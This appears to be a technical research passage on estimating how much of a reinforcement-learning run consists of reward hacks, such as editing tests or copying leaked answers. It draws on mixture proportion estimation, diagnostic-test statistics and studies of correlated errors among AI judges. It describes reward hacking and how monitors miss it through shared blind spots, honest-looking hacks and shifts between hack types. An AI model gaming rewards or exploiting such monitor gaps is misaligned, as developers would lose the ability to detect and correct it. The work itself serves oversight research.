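Medical researchers make this assumption so readily that it's easy to miss. Walter and Irwig analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, which three radiologists had checked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. They estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition, and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases and raised false alarms for 1% to 3.5% of healthy men. The counts fit equally well if the two groups are swapped, so that 94.6% of the men have thickened linings and each radiologist misses at least 96% of them.

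Nobody would believe that, because we have good reason to think radiologists do better than chance. Walter and Irwig's calculation started from the majority opinion on each X-ray, which leads the algorithm to the sensible solution. A developer who starts from the monitors' majority vote likewise assumes that the monitors do better than chance.

The method also needs a lot of data. Even with 1,692 men, the estimate of 5.4% had a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

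### Shared blind spots

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that it may nearly hold for advisers who haven't communicated, or for algorithms that use different design principles or sources of information. Several recent studies have found that language models mostly don't meet that standard.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. Three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express the loss of information, the researchers convert n judges with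 average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this measure, the three frontier judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges, made from five smaller open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of only 0.21 but were equivalent to just 3.5 independent judges.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how correlation adds to joint errors. If two monitors miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of hacks, and their misses have correlation ρ, they both miss a fraction

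p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two monitors that each miss 20% of hacks would both miss 4% of hacks if their misses were independent, but 13% if their misses had a correlation of 0.56.

Using different kinds of model doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, which would favour a mixed panel. But it also found more similar errors among accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as capability rises. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, frontier judges from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as judges from a single company (0.40). Pairing a frontier judge with a small open model lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the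 time.

Reading a model's internal activations instead of its answers also doesn't help much. Gorbett and colleagues compared the two in 15 open models, using true and false statements. Simple classifiers trained on activations were wrong on the same statements less often than the models' written answers, but only because the classifiers were more accurate. Their error correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different type of judge.

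None of these studies concerns reward hacking, so the numbers may not carry over. But a blind spot shared by the monitors could still make the method underestimate the hack share. Suppose that 1,000 rollouts contain 100 obvious hacks, 800 subtle hacks and 100 honest attempts. Each monitor flags 80% of the obvious hacks, but only 20% of the subtle hacks, the same rate as for honest attempts. The flags then look as if they came from 100 hacks and 900 honest attempts, so the method estimates a hack share of 10% when the true figure is 90%.

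Every monitor in this example beats chance, flagging about 27% of all hacks and 20% of honest rollouts. The only assumption that fails is that the monitors err independently. A hack that one monitor misses is probably subtle, so the others will tend to miss it too. Adding monitors with the same blind spot wouldn't expose the error. Walter and Irwig point out that a fourth observer supplies more numbers than the model needs, so the extra ones can be used to test whether the model fits, but here it would fit perfectly even though its groups were wrong.

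Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error, so the frequency of such cases is a lower bound on how often they accept the same false statement. A developer could try something similar by asking judges in separate prompts whether a rollout is a hack and whether it is an honest solution.

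This check misses judges that are consistently wrong. A model that wrongly accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" doesn't contradict itself, so without knowing the answer we can't distinguish it from a model that is right. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the false statements that two models both accepted in writing. For the classifiers trained on activations, the range was 5% to 77%. The remaining shared errors were consistent reversals, which swap the labels on a single pair of statements.

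### When monitors do worse than chance

The better-than-chance assumption can fail during a run even if the monitors never change. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of hacks that edit the tests, 5% of hacks that copy a leaked answer, and 20% of honest attempts. If half of the hacks edit the tests, it flags 42.5% of all hacks, which is more than twice its rate for honest attempts. If the share that edit the tests falls below one fifth, it flags hacks less often than honest attempts. Lyu and colleagues saw one hack overtake another in several of their runs, so a change like this is plausible.

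Once all the hacks are copied answers, three independent monitors of this type would lead the developer to a confident but wrong estimate. If the true hack share were 90% and the developer assumed that the monitors beat chance, the formula would return 10%.

When a run repeats a single trick, this method's assumption that the monitors err independently becomes more plausible. Monitors' errors often coincide when some hacks are harder to spot than others, and near-identical hacks are about equally hard to spot. But whether the monitors beat chance depends almost entirely on how they respond to that one trick.

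Anomaly detectors are a particularly bad choice for the panel. The median rule, for example, beats chance only while hacks are in the minority. Using mostly such detectors would again mean assuming that hacks are rare, even though the stated assumption would be about monitors.

A developer can test whether a monitor beats chance by comparing its flags on a few known hacks and a few known honest rollouts. The language model that judged GRIFT's clusters seems to pass a rough version of this test. Even at step 20 of the maths run, it labelled 55% of examples in the "honest" cluster as honest, against 31% in the "hacking" cluster. That gap would be enough to distinguish a hack share of 10% from one of 90%, if the examples were typical of the trained model's rollouts at that step.

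## How can a trusted sample reveal how much of a run is hacking?

A trusted sample is a set of rollouts that a developer knows, by other means, to be honest. Comparing it with current rollouts gives a minimum for the share of current rollouts that are hacks. If honest rollouts usually show some behaviour and current ones rarely do, most of the current ones can't be honest. This works however common hacking is. The trusted sample also identifies which group of rollouts is honest, something unlabelled rollouts alone can't do because of label switching. However, the comparison misses hacks that resemble honest work and counts changes in honest behaviour as hacking.

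The general problem is mixture proportion estimation, also called class-prior estimation, which uses samples from a mixture and from one of its components to estimate that component's share of the mixture. Here the mixture is Q, the known component is G, and the target is the honest share, 1 − h. This estimation is one half of learning from positive and unlabelled data, and the other half is building a classifier for individual items. In that literature, "positive" means the class with known examples, so here the honest rollouts are the positives.

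### A lower bound on the hack share

Let A be any behaviour that a rollout may or may not show, such as checking the answer before giving it. Write Q(A), G(A) and B(A) for the fractions of current rollouts, honest rollouts and hacks that show it. Since B(A) can't be negative, the mixture equation gives

Q(A) = (1 − h)G(A) + hB(A) ≥ (1 − h)G(A)

and dividing by G(A) gives

1 − h ≤ Q(A)/G(A), so h ≥ 1 − Q(A)/G(A)

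Suppose that 60% of trusted rollouts show the behaviour but only 12% of current ones do. The honest share of current rollouts is then at most 0.12/0.60, or 20%, so at least 80% are not honest. If 300 of 1,000 current rollouts were honest, for example, about 180 of them would show the behaviour, but only 120 in the whole batch do.

The developer can try many behaviours and keep the smallest ratio, without knowing what the hacks look like. This also works for new behaviours that honest rollouts never show. If 70% of current rollouts edit the test file and honest ones never do, then not editing the file is a behaviour with G(A) = 1 and Q(A) = 0.3, so the hack share is at least 70%.

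Samples are finite, so the bound needs a safety margin. With 500 trusted and 500 current rollouts, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sample averages, gives 95% confidence that Q(A) is below 18.1% and G(A) is above 53.9%. This lowers the guaranteed minimum share of hacking from 80% to 66%. A developer who tried 1,000 behaviours and kept the best would need wider margins, and the minimum would fall to 55%.

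In *Semi-supervised novelty detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2009) prove a version of this bound for a whole family of classifiers at once, treating each classifier's verdict as a behaviour. The bound holds for any G, B and h, and they do not assume that the unknown class is rare. If the minimum is above zero, the developer can also conclude that the batch contains some rollouts that are not of the trusted kind.

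### Why the exact share is out of reach

The bound leaves a range of possible hack shares. All three rows of this table agree with the example above.

| Hack share | Honest rollouts that show the behaviour | Hacks that show the behaviour | All current rollouts that show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0% | 12% |
| 90% | 60% | 6.7% | 12% |
| 100% | – | 12% | 12% |

Looking at more behaviours narrows the range of possible shares but doesn't reduce it to a single value. Blanchard and colleagues show that the share isn't identifiable even if we know G and Q perfectly, because the relabelling that was possible with unlabelled data still works in one direction. We can count any random portion of the honest rollouts as hacks that happen to look honest, which raises h and changes B but leaves G and Q the same.

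Irreducibility removes the ambiguity. It is the condition that B contains no share of G, meaning that we can't write B as γG + (1 − γ)R for any distribution R and any γ above zero. Dividing the mixture equation by G(A) shows why this helps:

Q(A)/G(A) = (1 − h) + h × B(A)/G(A)

If B is irreducible, we can choose A to make the last term zero or as close to zero as we like. The smallest ratio then equals the honest share.

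The easiest way to satisfy the irreducibility condition is through an anchor set, a behaviour that some honest rollouts show, even if only a few, and no hack ever does. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) lists several conditions of this kind and notes that all of them imply irreducibility. The strictest is that the two classes don't overlap at all.

Overlapping classes can also meet the condition. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) gives the example of two Gaussians with different centres, which meet it if the known class is at least as spread out as the unknown one. A run that repeats a single trick would probably qualify, although density detectors do especially badly on such runs. If the hacks were instead twice as spread out as honest rollouts, with centres three honest standard deviations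 apart, B(A)/G(A) would never fall below 0.11, and the estimate would count about 11% of the hacks as honest.

If a fraction β of B is indistinguishable from G, the smallest ratio gives an estimated hack share of h(1 − β). Suppose 90% of rollouts are hacks and a third of these look exactly like honest work on everything the developer measures. The estimate would be 60%. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions could easily cause this kind of underestimate. A better measurement might lower β, but nobody can check irreducibility directly, because there is no separate sample from B.

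For the same reason, the method has no matching upper bound. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, at least for continuous data, no useful upper bound on h holds for all distributions, because the unknown class can be arbitrarily hard to tell from the known one. So a low estimate is not a good reason to continue a run, although a high one is a good reason to stop it.

### Kernel embedding

Finding the smallest ratio over every possible behaviour isn't practical, so researchers have looked for efficient approximations. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. With a kernel, they can represent a whole sample as one point in an abstract space, called its embedding. Applied to rollouts, their method would work as follows:

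1. Compute the embeddings of the trusted sample and the current rollouts.
2. Draw a line from the trusted point through the current point and continue beyond it. Each position on the line represents λQ + (1 − λ)G. The trusted sample is at λ = 0, the current rollouts are at λ = 1, and the hacks are at λ = 1/h.
3. At each position, find the distance to the nearest embedding that some reweighting of the observed rollouts could produce. The weights can't be negative.
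4. Find where this distance starts to rise, and take h = 1/λ at that position.

The earlier example shows why the distance rises. At position λ, the behaviour's frequency is 0.12λ + 0.60(1 − λ). It reaches zero at λ = 1.25 and is negative beyond that, which is impossible for a real set of rollouts. The corresponding hack share is 1/1.25, or 80%, the same as the lower bound.

With real samples, the distance rises gradually, so Ramaswamy and colleagues look for the point where its slope crosses a threshold. They propose two rules for choosing the threshold and call the resulting versions KM1 and KM2. Their published algorithm stops searching at λ = 10, so it can't return an estimate of the hack share below 10%, even for a run with no hacking. A developer who wanted to use it early in training would have to extend the search.

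### Best bin estimation

Best bin estimation, from Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, returns to the ratio Q(A)/G(A) and uses a classifier to choose A. In this setting, the steps are:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish trusted rollouts from current ones, keeping part of both samples aside.
2. Score the rollouts that were kept aside. A high score means that a rollout looks like a trusted one.
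3. For each threshold c, compute Q(c) and G(c), the fractions of current and trusted rollouts that score at least c.
4. Choose the threshold that minimises Q(c)/G(c) plus a margin for sampling error, and report Q(c)/G(c) as the honest share.

The margin is proportional to 1/G(c). Without the margin, the method would tend to choose an extreme threshold that only a few rollouts pass, where the ratio could be low by chance.

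The estimate is accurate if some honest rollouts and no hacks pass a given threshold. Otherwise, the estimated honest share is too high by h × B(c)/G(c), where h is the fraction of rollouts that are hacks, and B(c) and G(c) are the fractions of hacks and honest rollouts that pass threshold c. For example, if h = 0.9 and the threshold passes 2% of hacks and 40% of honest rollouts, the estimated honest share would be 14.5% instead of 10%.

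Jain and colleagues prove that a whole rollout can be reduced to one score without losing any information needed to estimate the share, provided the score comes from an ideal classifier. Garg and colleagues point out that training may not produce one. They construct an example with two triangular clouds of points in which the best-fitting linear classifier ranks points in the wrong order overall but still has a pure bin, so best bin estimation works.

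Another problem is that large neural networks can memorise every unlabelled example as "unlabelled", including those from the known class. Garg and colleagues' full method, (TED)ⁿ, therefore alternates between estimating the honest share and retraining the classifier. Before each retraining, it sets aside that fraction of the current rollouts, choosing those that look most honest. The classifier then learns to separate the trusted sample from the remaining rollouts.

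### Regrouping

In *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) try to reduce the bias that arises when the unknown class contains some of the known one. They train a classifier as above, copy the 10% of unlabelled items that look most like the known class into the known sample, then run any existing estimator. In an illustration where the known class's true share is 0.5, ordinary estimators would return 0.7 without the copying step and 0.51 with it.

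If A is the region from which the copied rollouts come, the regrouped estimate of the honest share approaches (1 − h) + hB(A). This is an improvement if B(A), the fraction of hacks that fall in A, is smaller than β, the fraction that would otherwise count as honest. But A holds 10% of all current rollouts, so the estimate can't fall below 10%. Regrouping is therefore unsuitable for a run that may be more than 90% hacks, unless the developer copies fewer rollouts than the default.

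Regrouping also cannot solve the identifiability problem in general. A run with 90% hacks, a third of which are identical to honest work, gives the same Q as a run with 60% hacks, none of which are. Any estimator that uses only Q and G must therefore return the same answer for both. Regrouping assumes that the unknown class overlaps with the known one in a particular way, and this assumption often works on real data.

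In *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) instead give a weaker condition under which the share can still be identified. They resample the data so that existing estimators work under this condition, and report better results than with regrouping.

### How accurate are the estimates?

The table gives average errors in percentage points. The share of the unknown class corresponds to the hack share.

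| Source | Estimator and data | Share of unknown class | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | KM2, waveforms | 56% to 81% | 3.2 with 400 items, 1.2 with 3,200 |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | KM2, parts of page layouts | 13% to 97% | 16.0 with 400 items, 3.3 with 3,200 |
| Garg and colleagues | (TED)ⁿ, film reviews | 50% | 0.8 |
| Garg and colleagues | (TED)ⁿ, photographs, ResNet classifier | 50% | 2.6 |
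| Garg and colleagues | (TED)ⁿ, photographs, simpler network | 50% | 22.5 |
| Yao and colleagues | KM1, nine datasets | Varied | 14.6, or 12.1 with regrouping |
| Yao and colleagues | KM2, nine datasets | Varied | 11.7, or 11.1 with regrouping |

Ramaswamy and colleagues average their errors over several class shares, and the ranges in the table come from how they divided each dataset. Their results on waveforms are encouraging because the unknown class was always the majority. The two results on photographs show how much the error depends on the classifier. With a poor classifier, an error of 22.5 points could make a run with 50% hacks look like one with about 28%.

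These estimators tend to perform worse when the unknown class is rare. Garg and colleagues left out their results for high shares of the known class on photographs and film reviews because all the methods gave trivial estimates. The sample size required by Ramaswamy and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also increases as the unknown class becomes rarer. It grows with 1/h², so it is 81 times as large at h = 0.1 as at h = 0.9. The guarantee is very cautious. If the two classes are moderately easy to separate, it requires about 50,000 items in each sample even at h = 0.9, whereas the experiments often gave good estimates with far fewer.

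A trusted sample is most useful late in a run, when within-batch monitors fail, because it describes G even if the batch contains hardly any honest rollouts. At h = 0.95, an error of three percentage points means the true honest share could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. That uncertainty matters little for deciding whether to stop the run, but it matters more for judging whether enough honest rollouts remain to retrain on.

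The worst case is much worse than these averages. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the lower bound can approach the true share arbitrarily slowly as the samples grow. For example, if the only behaviour that separates honest work from hacking occurs in one honest rollout in 10,000, a trusted sample of 1,000 would probably not contain it. An anchor set that is reasonably common rules out such cases, and the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size.

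Recent work has mostly improved the error bars. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) shows that, if the ratio between the two densities has a certain additive form, the estimated share follows a normal distribution in large samples, which is the usual basis for confidence intervals. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) studies a situation closer to a training run, where the share of the known class differs between an earlier and a later population. Its kernel estimator has an explicit formula and an error bound that users can compute from their data.

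Estimators can also systematically overestimate the share of the known class, which here would hide some of the hacking. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a penalty, introduced by du Plessis and colleagues, that removes this bias from one family of estimators.

### Sorting individual rollouts

The trusted sample can also help to find the hacks themselves. Write q, g and b for the densities of current rollouts, honest rollouts and hacks. Then

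q/g = (1 − h) + h × b/g

The left side compares current rollouts with trusted ones, so a classifier trained to tell those two samples apart can estimate it. The right side rises whenever b/g does, so the same classifier also ranks rollouts correctly from most honest to most hack-like, at any hack share above zero. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best test for telling the two samples apart is also the best test for telling hacks from honest rollouts. They also show that classifier errors do more harm when the unknown class, here the hacks, is rare, roughly in proportion to 1/h.

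A developer needs the hack share h to turn the ranking into probabilities. A current rollout is honest with probability (1 − h)g/q. In the running example with h = 0.8, every rollout that shows the behaviour is honest, compared with 9% of those that don't. If h were 0.9, only half of the rollouts that show the behaviour would be honest. This matters when a developer selects rollouts for retraining, because the lower bound on h gives the highest estimate of each rollout's chance of being honest.

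*A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to train a classifier without first estimating the known class's share of the unlabelled data. The paper compares it with rank pruning, an older method that treats unlabelled items as negatives, some of them mislabelled. Rank pruning did worse than random guessing on two datasets in which the known class made up 64% and 90% of the unlabelled data. In a training run, those figures would correspond to hack shares of 36% and 10%, so rank pruning too would be a poor choice early on.

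### What a sample of known hacks adds

A developer may have examples of a particular hack instead of a trusted sample. Let K be the distribution of that kind of hack and k its share of current rollouts. The same argument as before gives

k ≤ Q(A)/K(A)

If 95% of known test-editing hacks overwrite the test file and 19% of current rollouts do, at most 20% of current rollouts are test-editing hacks. The true figure may be lower, since other rollouts may also overwrite the file.

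This upper bound does not cover new kinds of hacks. If the model switched from editing tests to copying leaked answers, the bound on test editing would fall towards zero while the total hack share stayed at 90%. A developer who watched only that bound would think the hacking had stopped.

Using both kinds of sample can give a strong reason to look for an unknown loophole. If at most 20% of rollouts are honest and at most 20% are test-editing hacks, at least 60% must be something else. Sanderson and Scott extend mixture proportion estimation to any number of known classes and one unknown class, assuming a stronger version of irreducibility. They also prove that in a two-class mixture, samples of both classes are enough to identify each class's share whenever the classes differ at all. Applying this result to rollouts would require a sample that represents every kind of hack in its current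 proportions.

### Hacks in the trusted sample

A trusted sample may contain hacks that nobody noticed. If they are the same kind as the current hacks, they have little effect on the estimate. For example, if hacks make up 90% of the current sample and 10% of the trusted one, the estimated honest share would be 0.1/0.9, or 11%, instead of 10%.

Jain and colleagues show how to correct this if honest rollouts also contain no share of hacks. Let a be the smallest ratio of current to trusted frequencies, and b the smallest ratio of trusted to current ones. The honest share is then

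a(1 − b)/(1 − ab)

In this example, a and b are both 0.111, and the formula returns 10%. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) also studies the case where neither sample is pure, and gives new conditions other than irreducibility that make both shares identifiable.

Old hacks of a different kind do more harm. If 5% of the trusted sample exploited a loophole that the developer has since closed, that exploit will not appear in current rollouts. Its ratio Q(A)/G(A) is zero, so the method would estimate the honest share of current rollouts as zero.

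### When honest behaviour changes

The same thing happens when honest behaviour changes, which is the main objection to using these methods on a training run. The calculation measures the share of current rollouts that can't have come from the trusted distribution. Training can make honest solutions shorter, more skilful or differently laid out, and the method counts all of these changes as hacking. Suppose the model used to check its answers in 60% of honest rollouts and now does so in 12%, because it has become more confident. The formula would give a hack share of at least 80%, even if the run contained no hacks.

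Searching for the smallest ratio makes this worse. If 5% of trusted rollouts used a layout that the model has since abandoned, the smallest ratio is zero, even if nothing else has changed. An estimator that selects A automatically will tend to find such differences.

One precaution is to choose behaviours in advance that honest work can hardly do without, such as reaching the correct intermediate results on a maths problem. This gives up the main attraction of the automatic estimators, but a change in style would no longer trigger an alarm. The developer can also ask how much honest behaviour would have to change to explain the result. If honest rollouts now show the behaviour at least c times as often as the trusted sample did, then

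h ≥ 1 − Q(A)/(cG(A))

In the running example, the minimum falls from 80% to 60% if honest rollouts show the behaviour half as often as before (c = 0.5). It reaches zero only if they show it a fifth as often (c = 0.2). The developer can judge whether a drop that large is believable.

Automatic classifiers tolerate less change. Chen, Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the extra errors their classifier makes when the known sample differs slightly from the current known class. If the two densities differ by at most 10% everywhere and some region contains only the known class, the limit is 22 percentage points, even with unlimited data. Actual errors may be much smaller, but a limit this high is of little practical help.

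The most direct remedy is to collect a new trusted sample from the current model, for example by having experts check its rollouts. But if experts can classify a random sample of current rollouts, the developer can just count the hacks. With 100 rollouts, the standard error is at most five percentage points, and the estimate doesn't require irreducibility or a stable G. Mixture proportion estimation is worth using only when checking is one-sided, meaning experts can confirm that some rollouts are honest but can't decide about the rest.

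Even then, the confirmed rollouts must be typical of all honest ones, an assumption called "selected completely at random". If experts can confirm only short solutions, the method will count long honest ones as hacks. A similar error can occur if the trusted sample comes from tasks with a scorer that the model can't fool, because honest work on those tasks may look different from honest work elsewhere.

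Ramaswamy, Garg, Yao and their colleagues tested their estimators on standard classification datasets, none of which involve reward hacking, so the errors in the table may not carry over to rollouts. The maths run of Wang, Pham and colleagues would be a good first test, because their swapped-answer check already gives the true hack share. Researchers could use confirmed honest rollouts from step 5 as the trusted sample and see how close the estimates come to the true 92% at step 20. They could then repeat the estimate with honest rollouts from step 20 to see how much of the error comes from changes in honest behaviour.

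## What can be learned by comparing checkpoints, models or tasks?

Comparing two batches of rollouts can show which behaviours are typical of hacks, provided the developer knows which batch contains more hacking. The developer doesn't need a trusted sample of honest rollouts, and the comparison works even if most rollouts in both batches are hacks. But it reveals little once almost every rollout in both batches is a hack, because the shares of hacks then barely differ.

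### The difference between two batches

Suppose two batches have hack shares h₁ and h₂ but the same G and B, the distributions of honest rollouts and of hacks. The mixture equation gives

Q₁ = (1 − h₁)G + h₁B

Q₂ = (1 − h₂)G + h₂B

and subtracting leaves

Q₁ − Q₂ = (h₁ − h₂)(B − G)

If batch 1 has a higher share of hacks than batch 2, h₁ − h₂ is positive. Any behaviour that is more common in batch 1 must then be more common among hacks than among honest rollouts. This holds whether the hack shares are 90% and 60% or 40% and 10%.

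Knowing which batch has more hacking also solves the label-swapping problem. Swapping the labels turns shares of 90% and 60% into 10% and 40%, so batch 1 would have less hacking than batch 2. A developer who knows that batch 1 has more can rule out the swapped labels.

The signal's strength depends on the gap between the two shares. Suppose 55% of hacks and 5% of honest rollouts overwrite a test file. The last column shows roughly how many rollouts each batch needs for the difference to be three times its standard error.

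| Hack shares | Gap | Rollouts that overwrite the file | Rollouts needed per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 0.8 | 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 60% and 90% | 0.3 | 35% and 50% | 190 |
| 95% and 98% | 0.03 | 52.5% and 54% | 20,000 |

Later checkpoints often hack more than earlier ones, but hacking may also decline, for example after a developer closes a loophole. A wrong guess about which checkpoint hacks more reverses every conclusion drawn from comparing them.

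The comparison also depends on which checkpoints are chosen. For each training run, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) starts with the earliest checkpoint and adds another whenever the reward has risen by at least 0.05. If hacking drives the reward, the chosen checkpoints should also cover a range of hack shares. The paper notes that infrequent saving can skip intermediate reward levels. If hacking spreads as fast as it did in the BigMath run, a developer has to save checkpoints every few steps to capture the change.

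### Ranking rollouts without knowing the hack shares

As with a trusted sample, a classifier that learns to tell the two batches apart can also rank individual rollouts. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, explain why this works. In terms of hacking, their result is

AUROC between batches = ½ + (h₁ − h₂)(AUROC for hacks − ½)

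The left side measures how well a score separates the batches, which requires no labels. The AUROC on the right measures how well the same score separates hacks from honest rollouts. When h₁ is greater than h₂, the two rise together, so the score that best separates the batches also best separates hacks from honest rollouts. If the developer is wrong about which of h₁ and h₂ is larger, the ranking reverses, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) notes that the classifier's labels then need flipping.

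A score that separates hacks from other samples with an AUROC of 0.9 would have an AUROC of 0.82 when used to separate a batch with 90% hacks from one with 10%. For batches with 98% and 95% hacks, the AUROC would be only 0.512, which is difficult to tell from the 0.5 of a useless score. Menon and colleagues also prove a limit on the ranking error that grows with 1/(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the larger and smaller shares of hacks. This factor is 1.25 for the first pair of batches and 33 for the second.

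Their experiments used randomly corrupted labels, which have the same mathematical effect as mixed batches. On a spam email dataset, flipping 20% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other lowered the AUROC on clean test data only from 0.975 to 0.951.

### What the hack shares add

Ranking doesn't tell a developer how many hacks a monitor misses. For that, the hack shares are useful. If a monitor flags a fraction F₁ of batch 1 and F₂ of batch 2, its true positive rate t and false positive rate f are

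t = ((1 − h₂)F₁ − (1 − h₁)F₂) / (h₁ − h₂)

f = (h₁F₂ − h₂F₁) / (h₁ − h₂)

For example, a monitor that flags 74% of a batch with 90% hacks and 56% of a batch with 60% hacks must catch 80% of hacks and wrongly flag 20% of honest rollouts. A developer who knows the share of hacks in each batch can calculate these rates without labelling any rollouts, but may need to check a sample from each batch to learn those shares.

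Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, use the same kind of correction to train classifiers. They prove that one unlabelled batch isn't enough to estimate an arbitrary classifier's error without bias, but two are enough if the share of each class is known and differs between the batches. In tests on handwritten digits, their classifier had an error rate of 2.3% when one class made up 90% of one batch and 10% of the other, and 4.2% when it made up 70% and 30%. Overstating or understating the shares by up to 20% hardly changed these results.

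The smallest gap in their experiments was 0.3, so this robustness may not extend to a saturated run. With shares of 98% and 95%, an error of one percentage point in F₂ changes the estimate of f by 33 points.

### Estimating the shares

If the shares are unknown, comparing two batches can sometimes reveal them too. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar problem with neutrons and gamma rays. Some radiation detectors respond to both, and a pure sample of either is very difficult to obtain, even in a laboratory. The paper calls such data two mutually contaminated samples, meaning that each contains some of the other's class.

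They give two conditions for identifying the shares and both distributions. One is that the fraction of hacks in batch 2 and the fraction of honest rollouts in batch 1 add up to less than one:

h₂ + (1 − h₁) < 1

This means h₁ is greater than h₂. The other is mutual irreducibility, which requires that neither G nor B contain any share of the other.

The calculation is equivalent to the correction by Jain and colleagues for a trusted sample that contains hacks, with batch 2 as that sample. Behaviours that only hacks show give the smallest ratio of batch 2 to batch 1 frequencies, r = h₂/h₁. Behaviours that only honest rollouts show give the smallest ratio the other way round, s = (1 − h₁)/(1 − h₂). Solving these two equations gives

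h₁ = (1 − s)/(1 − rs) and h₂ = rh₁

With r = 2/3 and s = 1/4, the hack shares are 90% and 60%, so the correction still works when both samples are mostly hacks.

If some hacks look exactly like honest work, infinitely many solutions can fit the same data, as *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2017) shows. At one extreme, batch 1 could be all hacks and batch 2 all honest. The calculation above gives the solution with the smallest gap between the shares, so the true gap, h₁ − h₂, could be larger.

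A run with many checkpoints doesn't require the order of all of them. Wu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision*, need to know it for only one pair:

1. Label every rollout in the batch with more hacking as a hack, and every rollout in the other batch as honest.
2. Train a classifier briefly on these labels, since neural networks tend to learn from correct labels before they memorise wrong ones.
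3. Keep the rollouts whose labels are most likely to be correct, and use them as samples of hacks and honest work to estimate the share in every batch.
4. Train the final classifier with these estimates.

The crude labels are more accurate than they look. If two batches are the same size and have hack shares of 90% and 60%, the labels are correct for 60% of all hacks and 80% of all honest rollouts. If the shares are 98% and 95%, however, the labels are correct for only 51% of hacks, which leaves the classifier little to learn from.

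### Two monitors and two batches

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved a related problem in medicine by applying two imperfect tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of disease. The six unknowns are two error rates for each test and one disease rate for each population. The tests give three independent numbers for each population, which makes six equations.

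Like the three-monitor method, this one assumes that the tests make independent errors. It also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations.

Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the first test missed 3.4% of cases and the second 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively. The similar figures are reassuring, but the check isn't fully independent because those patients seem to come from the same sanatorium study.

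As with the chest X-rays, a mirror-image solution fits equally well. In this one, the school group has more disease than the sanatorium. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test beats chance. Knowing that tuberculosis is more common in a sanatorium than in a school would also rule it out. Similarly, a developer who knows which batch has more hacking can rule out the mirror-image solution without assuming that either monitor beats chance.

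The two populations can also come from one checkpoint. *Large-scale evaluation of bacteriological-based method and qPCR performance for Brucellosis diagnosis* divided cattle and buffaloes into four populations by species and antibody results, because infection rates were expected to differ between them. A developer could divide rollouts by problem difficulty, if the model hacks more often on hard problems. The monitors would need the same error rates on easy and hard problems, which is doubtful if harder problems lead to longer or messier solutions.

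Precision is another difficulty. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* warns that such designs need large samples and suggests starting with a pilot study that uses a trusted test. In a pilot for rollouts, experts could check a small sample.

### When the hacks change between batches

All these methods assume that G and B are the same in both batches, but training changes how a model works and how it hacks. If the hacks in batch 1 follow a new distribution B′, the difference becomes

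Q₁ − Q₂ = (h₁ − h₂)(B − G) + h₁(B′ − B)

When hacks make up 98% of one sample and 95% of the other, the difference between hacks and honest work has a weight of 0.03 in the comparison, while the change in the hacks themselves has a weight of 0.98. Even a small change in how the model words its hacks could therefore hide the difference between hacks and honest work. With shares of 90% and 10%, the weights are 0.8 and 0.9, so it would take a much larger change to hide that difference.

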